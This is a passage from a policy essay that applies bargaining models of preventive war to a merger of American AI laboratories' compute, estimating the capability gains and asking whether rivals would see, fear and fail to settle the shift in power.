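| 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
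| 3 | 2 | 0.41 | Never |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | Never | Never |

When the rising state sets the terms, raising the cost of war from 1 to 3 hardly changes the threshold. The higher cost makes attacking now less attractive, but it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later, and the two effects nearly cancel. At a cost of 4, war is worth only one unit to the declining state, and the rising state can give it that much from this period's prize, so no fall in *q*, however large, leads to war.

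The thresholds in the last column are much more reassuring, because a state that can set the terms keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell makes a similar assumption in his model of preventive war, where fighting permanently destroys a fraction *w* of the prize. If the states are very patient, the declining one attacks when its rival's chance of winning rises by more than *w*/(1 − *w*). If war would destroy 10% of the prize, the rise must be over 11 percentage points, and if it would destroy 25%, over 33. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, which is one reason nuclear weapons matter so much to the argument. In practice neither side dictates every term, so the true threshold probably lies between the two columns.

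A declining state is also harder to satisfy with concessions if it is patient, meaning that its leaders care about their country's position decades from now. With *d* = 0.5, the whole prize is worth only two units and an even chance of winning it is worth one, so the rising state can always offer enough to prevent war. With *d* = 0.95 and a cost of 1, a fall in the chance of victory from 0.50 to 0.47 is enough to cause war if the rising state sets the terms.

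The same loss of power is less dangerous if it happens slowly. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in four steps of five percentage points, with *c* = 1 and the rising state setting the terms. The rising state can keep the peace by conceding 0.85 of the prize in the first period, then 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and only 0.20 per period after that. The declining state ends up as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but the rising state never has to concede more than the prize yields in a period.

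*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein's philosophical study of possible conflict between people and AI systems, cites the political scientist Jack Levy for further reasons why speed matters. A rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival. Its leaders may also take the speed of the shift as a sign of how far ahead the rival will eventually be.

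### When defeat is worse than getting nothing

The worked example assumes that the worst a stronger rival can do is take the prize. But leaders might believe that the rival would also end their country's independence or remove them from power. Suppose they value this outcome at −10 units, compared with +10 for winning the prize, and expect it whether they lose a war or submit later.

With *c* = 4 and an even chance of victory, war now is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) − 4 = −4 units. If the chance of victory is about to fall to 0.3, war in the next period will be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) − 4 = −8, and submitting would be worse, at −10. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2 units, so the state attacks. It would attack whenever *q* was below 0.42. A cost of 4 was enough to rule out war before, but the cost would have to be 8 to rule it out here, because the distance between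 the best and worst outcomes has doubled.

A state that fears domination by a rising rival would give up everything in dispute to avoid war if it could be sure that the rival would then stop. The rival may intend to stop, but it faces a commitment problem: its promise is not credible because little would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. The incentive to attack therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe a stronger rival would do. For compute, the relevant belief would be that a lead in AI could give one state lasting control over the others.

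### Bargaining over power itself

The most important objection is that states can negotiate over the shift in power as well as over what they are disputing. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state might protect itself by giving away some of its new strength. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory let others make compensating gains. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows, in a model with complete information, that shifts never lead to war when states can negotiate over whatever determines their power. Chadefaux points out that states have created demilitarised zones and abandoned arms programmes for this reason.

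In the worked example, the declining state attacks when war would cost it 1 unit and the shift would reduce its chance of victory to 0.3. But the rising state could limit its gain in power so that the declining state's chance fell only to 0.44. Peace would then be possible and would leave the rising state with about 6 units. A war now would leave it with 4 if its costs were also 1, so it would benefit from restraining itself.

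*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) considers disputes over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as territory. In its model, states never fight as long as a small transfer causes only a small change in power, even though each concession weakens the state that makes it and invites further demands. The stronger state takes the territory in small pieces, none of which is worth a war to the weaker state. War can break out over an object such as a mountain pass, because transferring it abruptly changes each side's odds of winning.

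Chips look well suited to this kind of bargaining because a government can cap a merger, carry it out in stages or give its rival part of the capacity. However, a small increase in compute might sometimes produce a large jump in what AI systems can do. Goldstein considers such jumps especially dangerous because they would resemble the mountain pass. Any transfer or limit would also have to be verifiable by the rival and hard for the rising state to reverse. If the rising state could regain the chips within a month, giving them up would reassure the rival little more than another promise would.

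In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises related work with Alexandre Debs, which concludes that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments. In their account, peace prevails if rivals can see those investments perfectly, because the state expects that investing would provoke an attack and so does not invest. Preventive war can therefore occur only when rivals are uncertain about what the state is investing in.

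This finding considerably narrows the conditions for preventive war, but it may not apply well to a compute merger. Two companies could combine their capacity for commercial reasons without considering how a foreign government would react. Their own government could block the deal only if it recognised the danger in time.

### What history can and cannot show

Another objection is that most shifts in power have not led to preventive war. Britain let the United States overtake it in the decades around 1900, and the Soviet Union lost its European allies and then broke apart between 1989 and 1991 without attacking the West. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, his claim leaves out the shifts that ended peacefully. Levy, in an article that Fearon cites, argues that preventive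 motives rarely cause a war by themselves.

The theory predicts war only when a shift in power is large and fast relative to the cost of fighting, so peaceful shifts do not refute it. The American rise was slow enough for Britain to adjust. The Soviet decline was fast, but a war to prevent it could have destroyed both sides. However, almost any peaceful shift can be explained away like this afterwards, because nobody measures *p*, *q* and *c* beforehand. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. The theory is more useful for identifying what makes war more likely than for predicting the outcome of a given crisis.

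The theory may also leave out some of the danger, because its basic form treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell considers a government that must share resources with a domestic opponent and is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. That government may prefer war even if a settlement would be better for the country as a whole, because it would get a larger share of what remained after the war. This can happen without a shift in power between states.

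Very expensive deterrence can also lead to war without a sudden shift in power. Powell points out that most bargaining models include the cost of war but not the cost of the weapons that prevent it. Suppose two very patient states together spend 8% of their resources on arms every year, while a war would permanently destroy 5%. At least one of them would prefer to fight, since victory would end the need for arms. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A long and expensive race to build data centres could create a similar incentive, even without a merger.

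### The argument about compute

To reach the conclusion that a compute merger would make an attack likely, the theory needs four premises:

- P1: The merger produces a large, fast shift in power.
- P2: The rival perceives the shift in time.
- P3: No credible promise can settle the dispute.
- P4: Force or sabotage could stop the shift at a bearable cost.

In the worked example, P1 concerns the gap between *p* and *q*, and P4 concerns the cost of acting and the chance of success. The example assumes P2, since both states know the odds in advance. P3 holds because the example also assumes that the rising state can offer nothing beyond this period's prize. If any premise is false, the rival may still be alarmed, but this argument does not show that it has a reason to attack.

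The premises are also in tension. A faster merger makes P1 more likely to hold, but it makes P2 less likely because the rival has less time to notice the shift, and P4 less likely because the rival has less time to prepare an attack. If a government learned of a transfer as quick as the Colossus 1 lease only after it was complete, it could no longer act on the better odds *p* and would have to bargain or fight at *q*.

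## How much capability and power a merger would add

The first premise, that a merger produces a large and fast shift in power, assumes that pooling compute leads to much more capable AI and that more capable AI soon gives a state more military or economic power. Merging the leading American laboratories would put the largest project almost a year ahead in compute, but probably less than that in capability. Turning capability into power could then take several years. AI that speeds up AI research could make these gains much larger.

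### Estimates for a national project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027 if its government combined private compute under one project and spent the same share of GDP on it as the country once spent on the Apollo programme. That run would be about 500 times the size of the largest when the paper was published and 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4. It would come about two years ahead of the existing trend.

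Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. The first assumes Apollo-scale spending of 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year. If 80% of that went on hardware for three years, and chips gave 30% more computation per dollar each year, the project could perform 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 100 days while running its chips at 40% of their peak speed. The second adds up the American share of Nvidia's past and projected sales, which comes to the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. Berg and Ho put the result at about 3 × 10^29 operations, though at 40% of peak speed it would be nearer 1.8 × 10^29. A single site of this size would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average, and they think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

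Most of this increase would come from new chips that Nvidia had not yet made. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five and bring scaling forward by about a year. They assume ample money and political support throughout. They also acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt such a project, could cut off its chip supply.

### What has changed since 2025

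Private companies have since spent more than the imagined government project would have. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. The United States had roughly 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and if its stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it passed 27 million around August 2026. That is more than a year ahead of Berg and Ho's date, although their total left out chips made by Google and other designers. Government money would now add proportionally less and would compete for the same scarce chips, so a national project could mainly change who directs the compute.

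The table uses figures for the end of 2025 to update the estimate for a merger. It uses fourfold annual growth, because OpenAI had the most compute and was growing at that rate. The result therefore shows how much sooner the largest laboratory would reach a given size. The last two rows assume that 72% of the world's operating compute is in the United States.

| Compute pooled | Total (million H100e) | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Months of growth gained |
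|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| The five best-supplied developers | 6.1 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| All American compute, if 12 million H100e operate worldwide | 8.6 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| All American compute, if 16 million operate worldwide | 11.5 | 6.6 | 16.3 |

A merger of the five developers would thus gain about 0.9 years. The five estimates can be added without double-counting because Epoch AI leaves out any capacity that a parent company rents to someone else. OpenAI's total is uncertain, and across its 90% interval the multiple ranges from 3.0 to 4.5, which corresponds to a gain of 9.5 to 13 months.

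All American compute would be almost seven times OpenAI's, a gain of 1.4 years, but no government could realistically direct all of it to one project, because so much of it serves other purposes. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute was used to choose what people see on social media in mid-2025. The five developers also have customers to serve. The half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and training would be roughly 0.87 million H100e at the company's year-end size. A government that devoted all 6.1 million H100e from the five developers to research would have seven times that amount, but it would have to cut off OpenAI's billion or so users and everyone who relied on the other four.

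The potential gain from a merger shrinks as the market becomes more concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic each came to use 40% of the world's AI compute, even a merger of every chip in the world would multiply either company's compute by only 2.5.

### What pooled compute buys

A laboratory can use extra compute to run more copies of a model, carry out more experiments, or train a larger model. Some of these uses benefit more from concentration than others, which matters because a merger between American laboratories concentrates the country's compute without increasing the total.

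A merger helps least with running copies of a model. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, so combining chips under one laboratory doesn't increase the total. A merger still helps if it puts the best model on chips that previously ran a weaker one. This gain could be substantial and come early, since it needs no new training. The merged laboratory could also let its best model work for much longer on one hard problem, which often improves the answer.

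Experiments would benefit more from a merger. Denain and Wu point out that before a model's final training run, companies use large amounts of compute to test ideas at various scales, generate training data, and train models they never release. Competing laboratories keep many of their results secret and so repeat each other's failures. Merging them would free some of that compute for new work.

A merger helps most with very large training runs, because five laboratories that each train an ordinary-sized model cannot combine them into one much better model. The merged project could in principle attempt a run 3.5 times larger than OpenAI could alone, if the sites could work together.

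However, a gain of 10.9 months in compute is not a gain of 10.9 months in capability. AI also improves through better algorithms, which Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an economic model of competition over AGI, takes to account for roughly 40–60% of progress at the frontier. If *a* is that share, *m* is the multiple of compute, *g* is annual growth, and the merger leaves the pace of algorithmic progress unchanged, then

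years of capability gained = (1 − *a*) × ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

For the five developers, this gives a lead of 4.4 to 6.5 months. The lead could grow, because a project with more compute for experiments may find better algorithms faster.

### Delays and lost variety

The project would not get these months immediately. Before a large training run, developers usually run a series of smaller trials to find faults. Berg and Ho suggest that these trials are partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more work than expected. Each trial depends on the results of the last, so extra chips do little to shorten the series.

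Reorganisation would also take time. The five developers use different chips and software, and their managers would have to agree on which projects to drop. A government might insist on security checks for thousands of staff. If all this delayed the project by three months, a capability gain of five months would fall to two. A badly managed merger could leave the country less advanced than it would have been without one.

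A single project may also explore fewer ideas. Suppose each of five laboratories pursues a different approach and has a 20% chance of an important discovery in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the merged project kept only the two approaches its managers liked best, and extra compute did not improve their odds, the chance would be 36%. Good managers could avoid this by keeping separate teams, and everyone in the project could then use a discovery immediately. But a national project would be under pressure to commit to one plan. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI and International Security* that a country could weaken itself by investing too heavily in the wrong approach. The OpenAI paper draws on interviews with senior national security figures.

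### How quickly rivals catch up

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had widened slightly from the three months found in an earlier measurement.

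Other measurements mostly agree, but the lag depends on the task. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. The best closed model was well ahead of both. In hacking and other cyber tasks, where a lead could matter most in a conflict, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The true lag may generally be longer, since developers can tune their models to do well on public tests.

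A merger that gained five months would roughly double a four-month lead. Rivals might erase the gain within the year, but this is not safe to assume. They now learn a great deal from models they can use and research they can read, and a secretive national project would give them less of both. These figures also compare only released models. The Cipher Brief quotes a security researcher who says China's unreleased models could make the real gap between the two countries smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

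Diffusion also equalises the quality of models more than the amount of work they can do. A rival with an equally good model but a seventh of the compute could run only about a seventh as many copies. But this advantage comes from a country's total stock of chips, so it gives a rival more reason to fear build-out or a seizure of foreign data centres than a merger between two laboratories in the same country.

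### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, a small lead may grow instead of fading. A better model would help build the next one sooner, which would help build the one after that. Compute would also matter more, because the automated researchers would run on the same chips as their experiments.

Suppose the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to compute raised to a power *α*. With 3.5 times the compute, research would go 1.9 times as fast if *α* were 0.5 and 1.4 times as fast if it were 0.25. In its first year, the project would gain almost 11 months of algorithmic progress in the first case and between four and five in the second, on top of its initial gain from larger training runs. The value of *α* is uncertain, and it would be low if researchers spent most of their time waiting for one experiment to finish before they could design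 another.

Sytsma models what happens to such a lead over time. His model includes the quality of each side's technology, how widely each uses it, and how much hardware each has. If *G* is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's and the follower's technology, and nothing else affects it, then

*G* after *t* years = *G* at the start × e^(*λt*)

A negative *λ* means rivals catch up, and a positive one means having a lead helps the leader extend it. Sytsma considers values from −0.30 to 0.50. If the leader's technology starts out 65% better, the lead after five years shrinks to 12% with a *λ* of −0.30 and grows to 128% with a *λ* of 0.1. With a *λ* of 0.50, the leader's technology would be over 400 times better, which is a reason not to take the formula literally over long periods.

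The upper value of *λ* comes from this calculation:

*λ* = share of the speed-up that rivals cannot copy × share of software progress that matters × (speed-up − 1) × 1.4

The figure of 1.4 corresponds to software efficiency that doubles every six months. With shares of 0.25 and 0.5 and a fourfold speed-up, *λ* is 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. He chose both shares for simplicity, and the result depends heavily on them. If rivals could copy all but 5% of the speed-up, *λ* would be only 0.1.

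Developers already use their own models for much of their programming, but how much this speeds up research as a whole is disputed. There is some reason to expect the effect to grow. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI has improved fastest on problems with clear right and wrong answers, and much of AI research consists of testing whether a change improves a measurable score. They also describe early breakthroughs in fields that had resisted human effort. But they find few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI could even slow a science down by improving the predictions made from flawed theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer.

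Sytsma finds that a lead can also become permanent without self-improving AI. Wide use of a system produces data that improves it, and the income it earns pays for more hardware. In his simulations, a follower that acts while the gap is small achieves much more than one that waits. He has economic measures in mind, but a government that accepted this finding would have a reason to respond to a merger early. His results assume that AGI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, so they describe what could follow from a great success in AI rather than the likely effects of today's systems.

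### From capability to power

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's compute could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The United States already has about seven times as much compute as China, by the customs-based estimates. If compute turned easily into power, this gap should already have changed the military balance a great deal. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that either AI was not yet capable enough to have this effect or people had not yet found the right ways to use it. If the second explanation is right, the balance could still change rapidly later, since a state could find better uses for compute it already has.

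The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank known as CNAS, looked at this step in a report published in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that even AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. A state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and the results would have to be worth the cost compared with other ways of doing them. The study describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

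- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

A lead in AI capability might even reduce a state's power, because losing control of the AI would harm the state that had it, and political upheaval could too. The study openly relies on informed speculation, so it is better evidence that a lead in capability could fail to bring power than of how often that would happen.

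Armed forces have often been slow to make use of new technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues in an interview that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well forces absorb it. He compared a military that cannot do so to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut. Recent American experience suggests the delay may not be long. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Department of War launched a generative AI platform 54 days after the order to do so. About six months later, the platform had 1.7 million active users, who had made 100,000 AI agents and processed 11 million documents. This is fast for any large organisation, but giving staff an AI assistant is much easier than changing how an army fights.

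New weapons would probably take longer. Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Pruet and colleagues consider a similar case, in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, which could threaten nuclear forces. Even then, the advances arrive over the following ten years, and a state would still have to build and deploy the sensors. Bringing this process forward by five months would hardly change the balance in the first year after a merger. Epoch AI notes that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long highly capable AI would take to develop particular technologies, so any such timetable is largely a guess.

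Software is the main exception. A state can use a new way to break into computer networks as soon as a model finds one, without building a factory or retraining an army. Cyber operations are therefore probably where a merger would add to a state's power soonest. Open-weight models also trail by more in this area than their overall average of four months. A state can use better plans just as quickly. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap, a move that looks attractive but turns out badly several steps later. A modest difference in capability could have a large effect if one side's AI can plan far enough ahead to set such traps and the other's cannot plan far enough ahead to avoid them. However, a state can only use compute that it can redirect in time. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring the delay between a government's decision to use compute for a national purpose and the capacity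 becoming available.

Economic power would grow more slowly still, because firms have to change how they work before they benefit from AI. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most economically, even though they lead in frontier models. This delay gives a lagging state time to adapt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient instead of relying on reaching AGI first. That advice makes sense only if a rival that reached it first could not quickly turn its lead into lasting dominance.

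A rival's incentive to attack depends more on whether power can rise abruptly than on the average speed of conversion. Pruet and colleagues contrast two cases. If AI's benefits grow gradually with compute, the weaker side would lose more by attacking than by accepting its position. If the benefits jump at some threshold, a small lead could be decisive, and the weaker side has a much stronger reason to attack before its rival reaches that threshold.

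Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, if there is one. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model by Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles within three years if AGI needs 2,500 times the compute of the largest training runs so far. At fourfold annual growth, developers would reach that level in 5.6 years, and a merger that multiplied the largest run by 3.5 would reduce this to 4.7. Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be at any point between today's largest run and one 2,500 times larger, measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the merger would take its owner past the threshold is then

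ln(3.5) / ln(2,500) = 16%

The merger would most likely leave its owner short of the threshold, but a rival that expected to lose its independence if the owner crossed the threshold might find a 16% risk very hard to accept.

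## Whether rivals would see the shift, fear it and fail to settle it

A foreign government would probably learn of a large compute merger within weeks, but would find it much harder to judge the merger's strategic value. Whether it considered an attack would depend on what its leaders believed about AI. If they thought a lead would bring lasting dominance, they would find it hard to trust promises about how the merged chips would be used. The evidence for all this is thin and consists mostly of theory, a few simple models, and games with few players.

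### What leaders would have to believe

The most direct treatment is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a 2025 study from RAND, an American research organisation. It uses four variables to judge how strongly a government would feel pressure to attack. Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives them as follows:

- the kind of shift in power that the government expects
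- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- what that measure would cost
- whether the government thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable

The study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will cause explosive economic growth and give its owner a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. These beliefs tend to go together, because someone who expects AI to automate AI research has a reason to hold all of them.

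A merger would mainly affect the first and last variables. Merging the five best-supplied American developers might gain them 4.4 to 6.5 months of capability, and a rival that accepted this estimate would have little reason to risk a war. It would have more reason if it thought the lead would help the merged developer pull further ahead. The stated reason for the merger also matters. If Washington announced it as a way to defeat China, Beijing would have evidence that conflict was coming. It would have much less evidence if two companies pooled their chips to save money.

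RAND's study of three scenarios concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The bargaining model may explain why. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning a war now, expects this to fall to 60% when its rival catches up, and would lose 4 units by fighting. War now is worth 10 × 0.8 − 4 = 4 units, and the best peace on offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.6 − 4) = 2.8, so the state attacks. A state whose chance was about to fall from 50% to 30% would not attack at the same cost. The country that carries out a merger may therefore become more likely to attack, particularly if its lead is large but temporary.

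RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reposted in Argentina, notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size.

### Why a case for racing is also a case for attack

Many advocates of an American AGI programme expect a decisive military advantage to go to the first country to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and ask how a rival would respond. If the advantage is decisive and the rival knows it, the American project threatens the rival's survival. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might then seem less dangerous than letting the project finish,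 so the premise used to justify racing also gives the rival a reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would be decisive only if military capability rose very rapidly and the new AI undermined nuclear deterrence. If capability rose gradually, other states could keep pace or intervene early. Their argument therefore does not establish that war is likely, but a government that justifies a merger by assuming a decisive advantage should also assume it when predicting how rivals will react.

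Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a significant risk of great-power conflict. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, might not know how far the project had got, or might think they had a good enough chance of winning the race themselves.

A merger weakens the last of these safeguards. A rival that is four months behind may prefer to keep racing, but it has less reason to do so if a merger suddenly doubles the gap. It could still keep up by stealing the leader's models and research, which Katzke and Futerman regard as an alternative to attack. A merged project with military-grade security would be harder to steal from, which might make an attack more attractive.

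### Whether China's leaders share the premise

China's public record offers only mixed evidence that its leaders expect AGI to bring dominance. The government's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, which suggests that officials see AI mainly as a source of growth. If so, they would regard a merger of American laboratories more as a commercial challenge than as a threat to the state. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI. Official plans and company statements are weak evidence of what a few senior leaders privately fear.

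Katzke and Futerman give little weight to the possibility that rivals are unaware, because an American race makes sense only if rivals are racing too. That argument is weaker for a compute merger, which companies may carry out for commercial reasons. But the merger itself could change a rival's beliefs. If Washington forced five competing companies into one project, Chinese officials would reasonably ask what the American government knew that they did not.

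Clark infers from RAND's finding that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become would help them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack. Not telling them is also risky, because leaders might then have to consider the problem for the first time during a crisis.

### What a rival could see

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could hide a superintelligence project, because rivals could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. These signs are more useful for detecting new computing capacity than for detecting a merger such as the Colossus 1 lease, which caused no major change in satellite images. To detect a merger, rivals might have to rely on other clues, such as customers losing service or staff moving between companies.

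Even a rival that knew exactly how many chips had changed hands would still not know whether they were being used to serve customers or to train a model that made earlier comparisons worthless. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of missile counts, because much of its progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess.

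A rival could therefore miss a real shift or see one that was not happening. Karl Mueller argues in his essay in the collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. The second premise of the argument for attack, that the rival perceives the shift in time, should therefore be read as a claim about what the rival believes. A government that wrongly believed a merger would soon leave it defenceless would have the same reason to attack as one that was right. Most mergers would probably bring only modest gains in capability, but this is reassuring only if the rival's analysts reach similar estimates.

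### Whether uncertainty is the main danger

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know that something important may be coming but cannot judge how close their rivals are. Each side may then treat the other's defensive steps as threats. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Shortening the period of uncertainty could therefore reduce the risk of war.

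Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions. They would not need to share one system, because separate systems that used common assumptions and testing methods might produce similar forecasts. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and that important governments and companies can observe benchmark results and the scale of training.

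This is a good argument for openness, but it supports a fast merger only if rivals can follow what the merged project does. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself a danger because competitors reduce their safety and security work. He notes that companies sometimes held back models for many months before release, while external testing now tends to last days or weeks. His timeline is also much shorter than hers. He predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

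Kreps is mainly concerned with misjudgement, but a commitment problem can lead to war without any, and neither speed nor openness solves it. If better information showed a rival that it would soon be at the leader's mercy, the rival would have more reason to attack than when it was unsure. Greater clarity reduces the risk of war if the truth is reassuring, or if the two sides can reach an agreement they trust.

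### Why promises about compute are hard to trust

If the merging country promised to use its chips for medicine and commerce, and not to seek dominance, its rival would struggle to check this, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or be used to plan a cyberattack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work in the same way, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

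Katzke and Futerman use related work by Vaynman and Andrew Coe to explain why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. At a data centre, inspectors would learn little about the work being done from an electricity meter, and far too much from a full record of every program.

The owner could also move chips from customers to research quickly. A state that broke its promise for a year and then returned every chip to customers would still have the models and discoveries it had made. If a lead in AI makes it easier to gain a larger one, the state might by then be too strong to punish.

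Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about agreements that cover only superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which inspectors could distinguish from ordinary AI facilities. They suggest that states keep those sites separate from military computing. They concede that this would be harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites, as Google and Nvidia have done on a smaller scale with ordinary models.

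Brief violations may also gain little. If the speed of AI research rises with the square root of compute, a laboratory that secretly doubled its research compute for three months would make 4.2 months of progress, an advantage of only 1.2 months. Monitoring could therefore be useful even if it took a few months to detect violations. Monitoring this slow would be much less useful near a threshold where a small advance brought a large increase in power.

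### Why aligned AGI might not lead to war

Sceptics can reasonably argue that AGI would not greatly raise the probability of war if it were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its operators intended. Many of its benefits, such as medicines and cheaper goods, are easy to share. AGI could also make agreements easier to monitor and, as Kreps hopes, improve leaders' forecasts. A government that understood how much it would lose in a war might be more willing to compromise.

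The earlier bargaining example shows how sharing could prevent war even if the leader kept most of the benefit. Fighting now is worth 4 units to the declining state, given an even chance of victory and a war cost of 1. Suppose AGI multiplies the total benefit by five from the next period onward, and the leader gives the declining state a tenth of it. The declining state then receives 0.5 units per period, worth 0.9 × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 4.5 units today, so it would do better to accept than to fight.

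But this calculation assumes that a war would prevent the gains from AGI. If the winner could still collect them, an even chance of victory would be worth about 22 units, and the rival would want nearly half of the enlarged benefit to keep the peace. Economic growth makes war less attractive only to the extent that fighting would destroy or delay that growth.

The promise to share also has the usual commitment problem, because the leader could later break it. Alignment does not solve this, since an AI system that obeys its government will help that government break its promises. A system that refused to help dominate other countries would protect the rival better, but only if the rival could confirm that it would refuse and that its owners could not retrain it. The sceptical case is therefore strongest where the leader can deliver benefits immediately or the rival keeps some means of defence,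 such as nuclear weapons.

### How China might respond to pooled Western compute

A larger American lead could also reduce the pressure to race. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that a country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down for safety work at a critical time. If pooling all Western compute sped up American development now, the United States could move more carefully later.

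Hadshar and Davidson doubt that events would go this way, because China would probably respond. They discuss several possible responses:

- China could centralise its own AI development, and might do so faster and more efficiently than the United States.
- It could try harder to steal the trained parameters of American models, and might begin sooner.
- It could try to slow American development, for example by blockading Taiwan.

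By the figures given earlier, the first response could cancel the whole advantage. An American merger would multiply the largest project's compute by 3.5 and a Chinese one by about four, so the ratio of the American project's compute to the Chinese project's would fall by an eighth. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that would set the American project back 1.7 months relative to China's. The United States would still have far more compute in total.

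If the American merger was meant to beat China, politicians might also find it harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead. But a single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it could have government security and fewer systems to protect. Forethought leaves open whether this would outweigh China's stronger motive to attack it.

Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralisation would probably intensify the race between the two countries. They stress their uncertainty and say they could be wrong if China lacked enough compute to compete, or if the American merger went unusually well. China's small share of world compute makes the first possibility plausible, but it would also make blockading Taiwan or stealing models relatively more attractive, since China could not match the American project by pooling chips alone.

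### What simple models show

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and do less to reduce risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which includes harm from accidents, misuse and instability between great powers. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting AGI first.

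Both countries accelerate whatever the other does if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

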